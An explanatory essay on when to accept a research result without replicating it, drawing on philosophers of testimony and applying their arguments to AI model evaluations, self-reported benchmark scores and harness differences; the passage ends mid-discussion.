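# When to accept a reported research result without replicating it

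## Why researchers use results they have not checked

Scientific and technical work depends on reports. An economist builds on a published estimate, or an engineer picks a component from the maker's data sheet, without repeating the measurement. Philosophers discuss this practice under the heading of testimony, which covers any report by which one person gives another a claim to believe, whether in a paper, a table of scores or a remark in a meeting. The main alternative to taking such a report as it stands is replication, in which an independent party repeats the study and compares the results. Replication is expensive and fairly rare, so most people who receive a report have to decide whether to act on it without replication. The same decision arises with a physics paper and with an AI developer's published tests of its own model.

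### A paper with 99 authors

In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a short article on charmed particles, which decay within a tiny fraction of a second. Its 99 authors came from laboratories in the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan. They fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave tracks that a camera can photograph. They found 47 charm events in the photographs. Ten of these failed the team's tests for a genuine decay, and the team used the other 37 to calculate how often light of that energy produces charm.

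The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, made this article the best-known example in the literature on scientific testimony. He asked one of the 99, the physicist William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, how such an experiment is done. Bugg said the experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The collaboration split into five geographic groups for the analysis. They looked through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47. One group, 40 physicists and technicians on the West Coast, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Hardwig gives no total, but if the other groups worked at the same rate, the analysis took around 180 person-years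 and the whole experiment around 280, or seven 40-year careers.

None of the authors could vouch for all of this. Hardwig writes that many of them would not even know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group had the skills to design and build the apparatus. Even a physicist who lived long enough to repeat the work alone would have finished long after anyone needed the answer. Bugg thought the team's measurement of how long charmed particles last was good, but he expected another group to improve on it within three years and the paper to be of no general interest within five.

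Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though less so for particle physics than an outsider might think. The same journal published 42 articles on elementary particles between late April and mid-July 1983. At least 11 had more than ten authors, and only five had a single author. Hardwig points out that most footnotes citing earlier work are appeals to authority, so even a lone author who takes a premise from one of them relies on evidence that someone else holds.

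### Hardwig's argument

Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B then has a good reason to believe the claim too, though one of an odd kind. B has reason to think that A carried out the necessary inquiry and knows what they are talking about, but this adds nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. A chain of people who each cite the next must also end with someone who has the evidence. Ten reviews repeating one laboratory's figure therefore give that figure no more support than the laboratory gave it.

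B may even lack the training to carry out the inquiry, judge A's evidence, or understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become less rational as their society learned more. To the objection that a responsible person should study the subject and judge for themselves, he replies that anyone can do this for a few chosen subjects, but someone who tried it for every subject would end up with crude, untested opinions on nearly everything. Asking a second expert about the first is often sensible, but B then has to rely on the second expert as well.

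So far this concerns laypeople and experts. The step that matters for research is the next one, where Hardwig argues that experts stand in the same relation to each other. He lays out a chain of five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and also that if *m* is true then *o* is true.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and also that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
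- E knows that D knows *p*.

Suppose that there is no other way to establish *p*, and that everyone who believes it has at least some of *m*, *n* and *o* only on another person's word. One could say that nobody knows *p*, but then much of modern science would not be knowledge, a conclusion Hardwig finds unattractive. If *p* is known, either D and E know it "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows it, and D and E may say only that *we* know it. In his 1985 paper, Hardwig left the choice to his readers but remarked that the second answer might be easier to accept. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, associate the community answer with that paper and the vicarious one with its 1991 successor.

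A person deciding whether to use *p* doesn't much need to know which of the two views is right, because on both, other people have the evidence, and the person's own grounds are what they know about those people.

Hardwig's 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, starts from what he calls the principle of testimony. If A (here the listener) has good reasons to think that B's belief in a claim is well founded, then A has good reasons to hold that belief too. As Rolin explains in *Trust in Science*, for A to have such reasons, B has to be honest, competent in the subject, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. In Hardwig's view, even competence rests partly on character, because becoming knowledgeable and staying up to date take self-discipline and persistence. Hardwig concludes that "the reliability of A's belief depends on the reliability of B's character".

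On this view, trust is more basic than data, which reverses the usual picture of science. In the charm experiment, a physicist outside the West Coast group had that group's third of the events only because the group reported them. If its members had been careless or dishonest, the physicist would have had no reliable data on those events. The physicist therefore had to trust the group's members in order to use their measurements. A scientific community, Hardwig wrote, has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members".

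In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) finds a gap in the reasoning, because the principle of testimony, taken literally, does not require trust. If A has good reasons to think that B has the evidence, a chain of justified beliefs links them, and A does not need to trust B. Kappel thinks Hardwig had in mind a harder and more common situation, in which the members of a project lack sufficient evidence that the others did their parts properly, but also have no sign that they did not. Most people who pick up a paper from a neighbouring field are in that position.

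Hardwig thought that fear of being caught could not replace good character, because misconduct is exposed too rarely and the penalties are too often missing or weak. He accepted that better institutions would reduce the need to rely on character, but wrote that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Other philosophers have disputed his conclusion. Some argue that a listener usually has indirect evidence of a speaker's sincerity and competence, and Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that scientists can act on a colleague's word without trusting it. None of them proposes that researchers check everything.

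### Small experiments and the words for checking them

Most cheap studies go unrepeated, as the enormous charm experiment did. According to Hardwig, scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". Rolin adds two reasons: checking everything would hold up other research, and scientists earn more credit for a new finding than for confirming an old one. She also cites the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht's distinction between opaque and translucent dependence on a colleague. Dependence is opaque when the recipient lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence, and translucent when the recipient has the expertise but took no part in the work because of a division of labour. Dependence on a small experiment in one's own field is usually translucent, since the recipient could check the result but has decided to spend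 the time on something else.

In an invented example, a researcher asks 60 students to read the same two-page text, 30 on paper and 30 on a screen, then gives them all a ten-question quiz. Those who read on paper average 7.1 correct answers, and those who read on a screen average 6.0. She mentions the result to a colleague over lunch and later publishes it.

Her remark at lunch and her article are both testimony. The article is also a self-report, meaning a result published by the party whose own work or product it describes. Nearly every research paper is a self-report, and there is nothing suspicious about that. The label matters more if she also sells printed textbooks, because she then has a stake in the result. Hardwig says that an expert's interest in the outcome can justify a layperson in refusing to defer to the expert. He observes that such an interest does much less damage between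 peers, since a peer can test the argument and find the bias. It therefore matters most to readers who are least able to check the result.

Suppose a second researcher asks for her spreadsheet and recomputes the two averages. This is a re-analysis, which recomputes a result from the original data or logs without collecting new data. It would catch a faulty formula, but it would probably not reveal that the students who read on screen had sat in a noisy room, because nobody recorded the noise. In a replication, the second researcher would instead recruit 60 new students, give them the same text and quiz, and compare the new averages with the old.

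### Tests of AI models

Giving the quiz to an AI model would make it an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An evaluation might measure a capability, such as answering chemistry questions or finding flaws in software, or a behaviour, such as giving false answers when a user presses for them. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which different parties can give to different models. When an independent party repeats an evaluation and compares the outcome, the replication is called a re-run.

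The stated conditions are an important part of that definition. A model takes a test inside a harness, which is the software around the model during the test: the prompts that pose the questions, the tools it may use (such as a calculator or web search), its memory, the number of retries it gets, and the limits on its time and computing. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, much as a student would with and without the textbook open.

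Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They may try several wordings of a prompt, supply worked examples or build better tools. Suppose a model gets four of ten questions right when testers simply paste them in, and seven after a week of such adjustments. Both scores are accurate, but the lower one would mislead someone who wants to know what the model is capable of. If a report doesn't describe the harness and the elicitation effort, its score is hard to interpret and the test is even harder to re-run.

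Developers publish many of these scores in a system card, a document that reports their evaluations of a model, usually at release. The developer typically chooses the tests, builds the harness, decides how much effort to put into elicitation and writes up the results. It is therefore reporting on its own product, which puts it in the same position as the textbook seller.

Outside parties also test models, but they seldom provide a second score to compare with the developer's. For *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), drew on three public collections of scores covering 447 models and 291 benchmarks. He found 194 verified pairs, cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark in a comparable way (Donahue 2026, *About This Project*). Only 15 benchmarks had enough of these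 pairs to compare the two sides, and in that comparison the developers' scores were on average five percentage points higher.

Few self-reported scores have a checked outside counterpart, because developers and outside evaluators mostly measure different things. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists 5,031 scores from a single outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, and 2,315 self-reported scores in the collection that gathers developers' claims, so a shortage of outside testing does not explain the gap. Most benchmarks appear in only one source. On these figures, at most about one self-reported score in twelve has an outside counterpart that passed the project's checks.

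Those checks rule out many candidates. For a clean match, both parties must have tested the same variant of the model on the same version and subset of the benchmark, with the same prompting, scoring and tools. One such match is for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Xiaomi reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The project had a language model judge whether two set-ups matched when the published details did not settle it, and its own audit lists 27 methodological problems, so another team might well get a number other than 194. The project's pages also disagree slightly about the totals (Donahue gives 449 models and 350 benchmarks), but they agree on the 15. A modest error in the matching would not change the overall findings much.

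If a developer writes its own test and keeps the tasks private, outsiders cannot re-run the test to check the reported score unless the developer gives them access.

### Three options

A reader of a report can accept it, check part of it, or have it replicated. Accepting it means proceeding as if the result were correct, which takes no effort at the time but carries any error into later work. Replication takes the most effort. The reading experiment would need 60 new students and perhaps a term's work, and an AI evaluation would need access to the model and the tasks, plus a harness close enough to the original for the two scores to be comparable.

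Between accepting a report on trust and replicating it in full, a recipient can check part of it. The recipient of the reading study could ask for the spreadsheet and redo the averages in an afternoon, or ask the author where the two groups sat. The recipient of a system card could request the logs of one evaluation or re-run 50 questions out of several hundred. Rolin describes a field study of research groups in which Wagenknecht found that scientists routinely made partial checks. They questioned their collaborators and compared the answers with what they already knew, which gave them a partial grasp of the evidence alongside their trust in the person.

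Researchers can also rely on other people's checks. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will use a theorem in their own proofs without checking its proof, but only after several experts have said that they checked it and found no errors. The paper argues that each additional expert adds assurance because people with different backgrounds go through a proof in different ways.

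The charm collaboration checked its own result without repeating the experiment. The few members who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about how they had analysed the pictures.

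## What entitles someone to believe a colleague's report

Ruth runs a laboratory that studies a parasite. The parasite needs a certain enzyme to live, so a drug that blocked the enzyme might cure the infection. A postdoc she hired ten months ago spent the winter testing 1,000 approved drugs on the enzyme and has now given her a spreadsheet with 67 hits. One is a common hay-fever tablet, which surprises her because nothing in its chemistry suggests that it would affect a parasite. She saw none of the tests, and she wants to include the tablet in a grant application due on Friday.

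Ruth is invented, but the senior scientist Rosalind Coleman described a real and much worse case in *Science* in 2023. One of her postdocs, whom she calls John, had made up the apparently groundbreaking data she had been presenting to other researchers. In the passage Machery quotes, she writes that she stopped reviewing John's original data after his exciting first results and had wanted the findings to be real.

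Some philosophers think Ruth may believe the postdoc unless something counts against him. Others think she first needs evidence about him, and still others think trusting him can itself be a good enough reason to believe him. Machery thinks she can use the result without believing it.

### Believing unless there is a reason not to

Often a hearer has no reason to believe something except the speaker's word, which seems like a weak basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability problem. Plato and Locke both considered testimony an inferior source of belief for this reason.

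C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge think a hearer can be entitled to believe a report without first having evidence that the speaker is reliable. As Graham explains in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), Burge's Acceptance Principle gives people a right to accept any claim that they understand and that someone presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that the function of reason is to arrive at truths. He concludes that the hearer already has some ground for accepting the statement, even without evidence of how often people tell the truth.

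In *Testimony* (1992), Coady argues against David Hume, who thought people believe reports because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they believe. If "experience" also includes what other people have checked, Hume's argument is circular, because each person knows about those checks only from testimony.

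In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) sets out the argument for the default view in order to attack it. According to that argument, people often gain knowledge from what others tell them, but a hearer generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. People must therefore have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy, or they would have no such knowledge.

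The hearer loses this right when she has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for believing a report. Kappel distinguishes three kinds. Ruth might learn that the postdoc is generally careless, or that he is careful but his instrument was faulty on the day he tested the tablet. Or she might find evidence against the claim itself, such as a published study in which the tablet had no effect on the enzyme.

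Ruth's surprise is evidence against the claim but not about the postdoc's trustworthiness. Fricker recommends that the hearer first estimate how trustworthy the speaker was before he spoke, then weigh that against how unlikely the claim is. If Ruth also trusted the postdoc less for reporting something surprising, she would count the surprise twice.

It is less clear how hard Ruth has to look for defeaters. If she doesn't have to look at all, Fricker argues, she may believe blindly. If she has to stay alert for any sign that the postdoc might be unreliable, she is already assessing him, and the default right has saved her no work. Coleman may have had no defeater while she was presenting John's results, but she had stopped looking at the data where she might have found one, and she felt that she deserved the humiliation. A defender of the default view could reply that she had a right to believe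 John but neglected her duty as his supervisor.

Peter Graham doubts Burge's argument but defends a default right on other grounds. In *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), by Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, he argues that most speakers have absorbed a social norm of giving people true and useful information, and follow it even when the listener doesn't care. He concludes that testimony is reliable, and that this is enough to justify the listener, even one who hasn't thought about it. Graham also points out that young children learn from what adults tell them, although they can't assess anyone's reliability. His argument depends on whether reports of the relevant kind are reliable. The norm might make the postdoc sincere, but a sincere postdoc could still get a difficult enzyme test wrong.

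### Evidence about the speaker

Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker competent and sincere. They want to explain knowledge from testimony entirely in terms of perception, memory and ordinary inference. Fricker, a modest reductionist, agrees with Coady that nobody could show, without using testimony, that testimony in general is reliable. Children learn their language and form much of their picture of the world by simply believing adults, and no adult can set all of that aside.

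Ruth needs to know only whether this postdoc is trustworthy about this result, and she can often find that out without taking his word for it. To do so, she may use everything else she knows, including what she has learned from other people.

Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent on the matter. Competence means that if the speaker sincerely made the statement on that occasion, it would be true. The definition covers one statement at a time because a person's general reliability can be a poor guide. Someone who gets many things wrong can still be right about what they had for breakfast, and a normally reliable person may be wrong about something difficult or something they care about deeply. The enzyme tests are difficult, and the postdoc's next job may depend on them.

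Fricker treats sincerity and competence differently. Ruth may take the postdoc to be sincere without investigating him in depth, as long as she watches for signs that he isn't and would react if she noticed any. She may presume competence only on everyday matters, such as people's own names and what they can see in front of them, because people are nearly always right about these. On other subjects, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. She has to know, for example, that the postdoc has learned to run this test and that he gets the right answer for drugs whose effect on the enzyme the laboratory already knows.

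A good track record helps, but Fricker thinks it is better to work out why the speaker made the statement. The postdoc might have listed the tablet because it blocks the enzyme. But he might also have listed it because a dye in the tablet distorted the colour reading, because he swapped two tubes, or because he invented the numbers. Ruth has good grounds to believe him if she can rule out the explanations in which the tablet doesn't block the enzyme.

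This account of sincerity works better for conversation than for written reports. Fricker argues that few people are expert deceivers and that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, but someone reading a spreadsheet can't observe that manner. John deceived even the head of the laboratory he worked in. Judging people by their manner also lets in prejudice. Rolin describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of, say, racist or sexist assumptions. Such a hearer will misjudge who is trustworthy, however carefully she watches.

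In a later chapter, *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, Fricker again rejects any presumption that other people are trustworthy. She argues that people have to establish by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances.

For someone outside the field, the observations have to be of a different kind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

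- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other's objections;
- whether further experts agree with one side;
- how people who can judge expertise rate the two, as shown by degrees and posts, for example;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

A grant committee member who knows nothing about enzymes could use this list if a rival laboratory disputed the postdoc's result. Goldman thought the track record might be the layperson's best evidence. Most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but they can see whether it happens when predicted. The committee member could likewise ask whether any drug from the postdoc's earlier lists later worked in patients. A researcher early in their career may have no such record, which leaves the committee member with weaker evidence.

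### Trust as a reason to believe

Paul Faulkner agrees with the reductionists that a listener needs a reason to believe a speaker, but he thinks that trust can provide one. He starts from what he calls the problem of cooperation. The listener wants information, while the speaker wants to influence the listener by being believed, and telling the truth may or may not serve that purpose. Faulkner compares this to the Trust Game, an economic experiment in which an investor hands money to a second player, who makes a gain on it and can share the proceeds or keep them. Without further information, the investor has no reason to hand over any money, and the listener has no reason to believe the speaker. Faulkner objects to Burge on the same grounds, since a perfectly rational speaker may have an interest in saying something false.

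Two contributors to the symposium doubt the comparison. Arnon Keren points out that people can share knowledge without losing it, which isn't true of money. Faulkner replies that the conflict comes from the speaker's wish for influence and would exist even though the speaker loses nothing by sharing information. Katherine Hawley observes that an investor who never takes a risk keeps their money, while a listener who never believes anyone stays ignorant, and she takes this to favour a default right to believe. Faulkner answers that ignorance is still better than error, but that can't be true for every decision. Ruth may lose a treatment if she leaves out a tablet that works, whereas she may lose a few weeks to retesting if she includes one that doesn't.

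Faulkner accepts that people usually have plenty of evidence about speakers, and that this evidence often settles whether to believe them. But sometimes a listener has what he calls affective trust. Ruth, for example, depends on the postdoc to tell her the truth, expects him to see this and be moved by it, and would resent it if he weren't. In trusting him this way, she presumes that he is trustworthy, so what he tells her seems probable to her. She can trust him this way even when the evidence leaves her in doubt.

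Edward Hinchman objects that a listener could then give herself a reason to believe something simply by deciding to trust. Faulkner accepts this consequence and doesn't find it implausible in a society that already has norms of trusting and telling the truth.

He also distinguishes reasonable belief from knowledge. A person might believe that spider silk is five times stronger than steel only because they trust the source. This belief may be reasonable, and bad experiments would not make it less so, but it is knowledge only if somebody did the science properly.

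Affective trust fits reports between colleagues in a laboratory better than reports in a journal. Hinchman describes a customer who expects a bank teller to transfer some money. Faulkner agrees that this isn't affective trust, because the customer expects the teller to do her job but doesn't expect her to respond to him personally. Most readers of a paper are in the customer's position, since its authors have never heard of them.

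Kappel also allows belief on trust without evidence, but in his reconstruction of Hardwig, trusting a source on a subject only means being disposed to accept what it reports on that subject. A belief formed this way is justified, or counts as knowledge, if the source is trustworthy on the subject and the listener's trust is both discriminating and sensitive to defeaters. Discriminating trust tends to pick out trustworthy sources, so someone who trusts everybody and happens upon an honest expert doesn't meet the condition. Being sensitive to defeaters means responding to reasons to doubt the report or its source.

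The listener doesn't need to know how the discrimination works, and other people may do the discriminating for her. If the university appoints only well-trained researchers, and colleagues in the laboratory would notice invented data, Ruth's trust may be discriminating even though she has never thought about it. Fricker could not accept this, because she holds that people must be able to defend their beliefs. Kappel bases his view on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, as beliefs from memory and eyesight usually do. He doesn't defend the theory, so his account will persuade only readers who already find reliabilism plausible.

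Coleman's trust in John did not meet Kappel's conditions. John wasn't trustworthy, and Coleman had stopped reviewing his data, where she was most likely to find a reason to doubt him. She could have changed only the second. A listener doesn't know whether the source is trustworthy, so before Friday Ruth can use only the part of Kappel's account that requires her to stay open to signs of trouble.

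### Relying on a report without trusting it

Machery denies that scientists have to trust their colleagues, though he doesn't deny that they do. For him, trusting someone to do something means being disposed to believe that they will succeed and to act on that assumption. Scientists succeed in reporting a result when they have good reasons for what they report. He thinks truth or knowledge would be too high a standard, because few reports outside the most mature sciences would meet it, and sincere belief would be too low, because a scientific paper is supposed to be more than a record of what its authors think.

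Relying on someone means being disposed to believe and act on the weaker assumption that they can do the thing and are trying to. They don't have to be good at it, and they may be trying out of self-interest or habit. Machery's example is baseball, where even the best hitters rarely succeed more than 350 times in 1,000. Ty Cobb averaged 366 over a 24-year career. A manager who bet at even odds that Cobb would get a hit his next time at bat would expect to lose money, but would still want him on the team.

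Trusting a colleague and merely relying on him also lead to different beliefs. If Ruth trusts the postdoc and has no reason to doubt the result, she believes that the tablet blocks the enzyme. If she merely relies on him, she believes that it might, and she can act on that. Machery compares this reliance to that of a lost hiker who asks directions from someone unsure of the way. The hiker follows the directions but asks again on meeting someone else.

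On Machery's account, relying on someone is justified if it rests on reasons that actually indicate that the person has the competence and intention to report on good grounds. A baseball manager who selects players by their recent averages has such reasons. Machery contrasts this with Raymond Domenech, a former manager of the French football team who admitted to consulting horoscopes. For Ruth, the postdoc's results on drugs with known effects would be a good indicator, but his confidence in the result probably would not.

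Immanuel Kant described a similar attitude in an example that Guy Longworth recalls in the symposium. A doctor has to do something for a patient in danger but cannot identify the illness. He judges from the symptoms that it is consumption, and accepts that someone else might judge better. Ruth could do much the same by calling the tablet a lead in her application and setting aside the first month's money to retest it.

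Critics might say that reliance is just another word for trust. If trusting a colleague only means assuming that they are competent and trying to get it right, then scientists still have to trust one another. Machery replies that people may use the word this way, as long as they notice how little it then means. Most people who hear that they should trust science take it to mean that scientists have good reasons for what they report. In the weaker sense, it would mean only that scientists are doing their best, perhaps often without success. He adds that in everyday English nobody would say that the hiker trusted the unsure informant.

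Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a volume on trust in epistemology, explains Annette Baier's distinction with a story about Kant, whose habits were supposedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by when he left the house. They relied on him, but they did not trust him, because they would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept. Coleman did feel betrayed. A scientist could take Machery's advice and still trust her colleagues in this sense, because she could still hold it against them if they cheated. Machery sets Baier's distinction aside because he asks only what scientists should do when they can't assume that a colleague has good reasons.

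Machery recommends that Coleman rely on colleagues as an alternative to giving up research or continuing to trust them when she thinks trust is unjustified. But John was not trying to report on good grounds, so anyone who relied on him in Machery's sense would also have made a false assumption. Checking his data would have protected Coleman better than a change of attitude. Machery recommends checking too, under the slogan "Rely on, and verify." He wants scientists to make a habit of questioning their collaborators' data and analyses, and notes that fraudsters' collaborators have rarely checked the data they received.

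He doesn't settle how unreliable a person can be before acting on their reports becomes unwise. A player who fails nearly two times in three can be the right choice for a baseball manager, who has to send somebody out to bat, but Ruth can leave the tablet out.

### An honest report for a different reader

An honest and competent author can still mislead a reader who has different things at stake. Torsten Wilholt explains why in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013). Anyone designing a study must trade off the reliability of its positive results, the reliability of its negative results, and its power, by which he means how often it delivers a definite result. The right balance depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

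Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 drugs really block the enzyme. The postdoc wanted candidates for a second, cheap test, so he set a low bar for calling something a hit. His test catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the 980 drugs that don't block the enzyme, a false-positive rate of 5%, which gives his total of 67 hits. The low bar makes sense for him because he will never look again at a drug he has missed, while a false hit takes up an afternoon.

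A colleague at another institute assumes the spreadsheet lists drugs that block the enzyme, and picks one at random for a two-year animal study. Only 18 of the 67 hits, about 27%, actually block it, so the colleague will probably spend two years on a drug that doesn't, even though the postdoc made no mistake and didn't lie.

With a much higher bar, the test might have flagged 10 of the 20 real blockers and only one of the other drugs. That list would suit the colleague, since ten of its eleven drugs would be real blockers. But suppose people have the same enzyme in their hearts, and blocking it is dangerous. A doctor who assumed that every drug missing from the list was harmless would be wrong about ten drugs, compared with two on the original list. The postdoc could reduce both kinds of error by marking doubtful drugs as undecided, but he would then classify fewer drugs.

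Wilholt concludes that, in the best case, trusting someone as a source of information includes relying on them to have the right attitude to the possible consequences of their work. According to Rolin, Wilholt calls this trust "in the moral sense". Readers need less of it if the author states the error rates, because they can then decide whether those rates are acceptable given what is at stake for them. A shared convention about what counts as a hit would also help. But a study involves many small choices of this kind, such as which failed tests to repeat, and few papers list them all.

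### What scientists do in practice

Wagenknecht's field study offers some evidence of how scientists handle their dependence on one another, though it covered only two research groups. Hardwig had said that trust must be at least partly blind. According to Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's 'Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust'*, Wagenknecht found that scientists looked for some evidence before trusting a collaborator. This was usually their own experience of working with the person, so trust took time to develop. They also questioned their collaborators, asked for second opinions and sometimes watched each other work. They relied on peer review and other people's replications too, though Wagenknecht thinks that trust in such institutions is also incomplete.

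Ruth's dependence on the postdoc is translucent where she knows enough to judge his work, and opaque where she doesn't. If she used to run enzyme tests herself, her dependence on him for those is translucent, because she can ask about his controls and recognise a bad answer. If he analysed the readings with a statistical method she never learned, her dependence on him for the analysis is opaque. She can still ask a statistician, or see whether the results fit what she knows about other drugs.

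Like Fricker, Rolin thinks that scientists may presume a colleague's honesty but should look for evidence of competence. Fricker bases the presumption of honesty on the fact that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. Rolin instead bases it on the view that evidence about a person's character is always incomplete and that it is morally wrong to doubt a colleague's honesty without a reason.

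This makes checking for fraud awkward, since asking to see someone's original data can sound like an accusation. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, whose work Rolin discusses in *Trust in Science*, warns that some scientists take close monitoring as disrespect and stop trying to deserve trust. Like Hardwig, she doubts that the threat of punishment is enough to keep scientists honest. A laboratory could avoid some of the awkwardness by routinely reviewing everyone's original data. Ruth would then have looked at the raw readings for the tablet without having to suspect anybody.

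### When no author can answer for the whole paper

Ruth can at least go back to the postdoc with questions. In a large collaboration, such as the charm experiment, there may be nobody who could answer them all. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla discuss how researchers at different sites, often from different disciplines, each make choices of the kind Wilholt describes, though no one controls or fully understands all of them. There may be nobody who weighed false positives against false negatives for the paper as a whole. One group may have been cautious and another generous, and the published number would combine the two.

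The three philosophers argue that a collaboration needs an explicit model of how its members work together, not just a list of authors. The model should include the members' differing interests and values and how these affect the methods. Even a small laboratory may have nobody who can fully explain a result. If the postdoc processed his readings with a former student's undocumented program, neither he nor Ruth can fully explain how the tablet got on the list.

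### Where the positions agree and differ

Most of these philosophers would want the postdoc to be competent to run the tests and sincere in reporting them. They would also want Ruth to have no undefeated defeater, meaning no information against the report that she can't answer. For instance, if she discovers that the instrument was faulty, she has an undefeated defeater until she learns that he repeated the test on a working one. Machery asks for less competence than the others, since a person can be worth relying on without being right most of the time.

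Accountability has narrower support. It means that somebody can explain the result and will answer for it if it is wrong. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla insist on it, and Faulkner's affective trust involves something like it, because the listener would resent being let down. Burge and Kappel don't list it as a condition of justified belief. It still helps someone who has to act on a result, because a person who can explain how they got the result can also help find out what went wrong.

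The positions differ mainly over how much Ruth has to know about these conditions. Suppose the spreadsheet had come by email from a stranger at a foreign institute, with no sign of anything wrong. Under Burge's principle, she may believe that the tablet blocks the enzyme. Fricker would say that Ruth may not believe it until she has learned something about the sender's competence. Kappel would ask whether the senders Ruth is ready to believe tend to be trustworthy, which seems doubtful when the emails are unsolicited. Faulkner would probably say that she should look for evidence, because she has no relationship with the stranger on which to base affective trust. Machery would let her retest the tablet because of the email without believing it, provided she had some genuine indication that the sender was able and trying to get it right.

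If the sender were instead a collaborator of twenty years whose results Ruth had often confirmed, almost all of them would let her believe the report. Machery would still encourage her to ask for the original data. She would also need to find out what threshold the collaborator had used for a hit.

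## What a report claims, and which parts a replication would test

The entry that surprised Ruth looks like a single statement, that the hay-fever tablet blocks the enzyme. Suppose the working enzyme turns a clear liquid yellow, and the liquid came out 70% paler than usual when the postdoc added the tablet. Anyone who accepts the entry and uses it in a grant application is accepting four claims:

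- **(a) The testers got this number.** The instrument did read 70%.
- **(b) Others would get it with the same setup.** A second laboratory using the same method would also read about 70%.
- **(c) The setup measures the property named.** The liquid was paler because the tablet blocked the enzyme.
- **(d) The property supports the conclusion drawn.** A drug that blocks the enzyme in a test tube might cure a patient.

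If a dye in the tablet hid the yellow, a second laboratory that copied the postdoc's method would add the same dye and get the same 70%. The replication would succeed and make Ruth more confident in a false result. Finding the mistake would require a different test, such as adding the tablet to liquid that had already turned yellow. Even if the tablet does block the enzyme, it may never reach the parasite inside a patient, and repeating the enzyme test would not reveal that either.

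A faithful replication tests (a) and (b), but it may not reveal errors in (c) and (d). The same is true of re-running an evaluation of an AI model.

### Whether the testers got the number

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with a post reporting many benchmark scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five of the figures after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy and 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, then went back to 4.2%. The post also changed the score it listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

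OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. If so, 4.2% and 2% may both be real measurements, but a reader cannot tell what produced either one. A re-run would only add a third figure without explaining the first two, so the original logs would be more useful. Outsiders would need OpenAI's help for either check, because the hallucination test is internal.

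### What counts as the same setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Its score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, published two scores for Astra on launch day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model playing the same restricted set of games.

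The main difference was in what each harness let the model remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit in its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at "high" effort. Effort doesn't explain the gap, because the Standard harness gave 54.8% at "high" and the Provider Adapter gave 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Someone who knew only the names of the model and the benchmark could re-run the test correctly and get anything from 17.5% to 99.9%.

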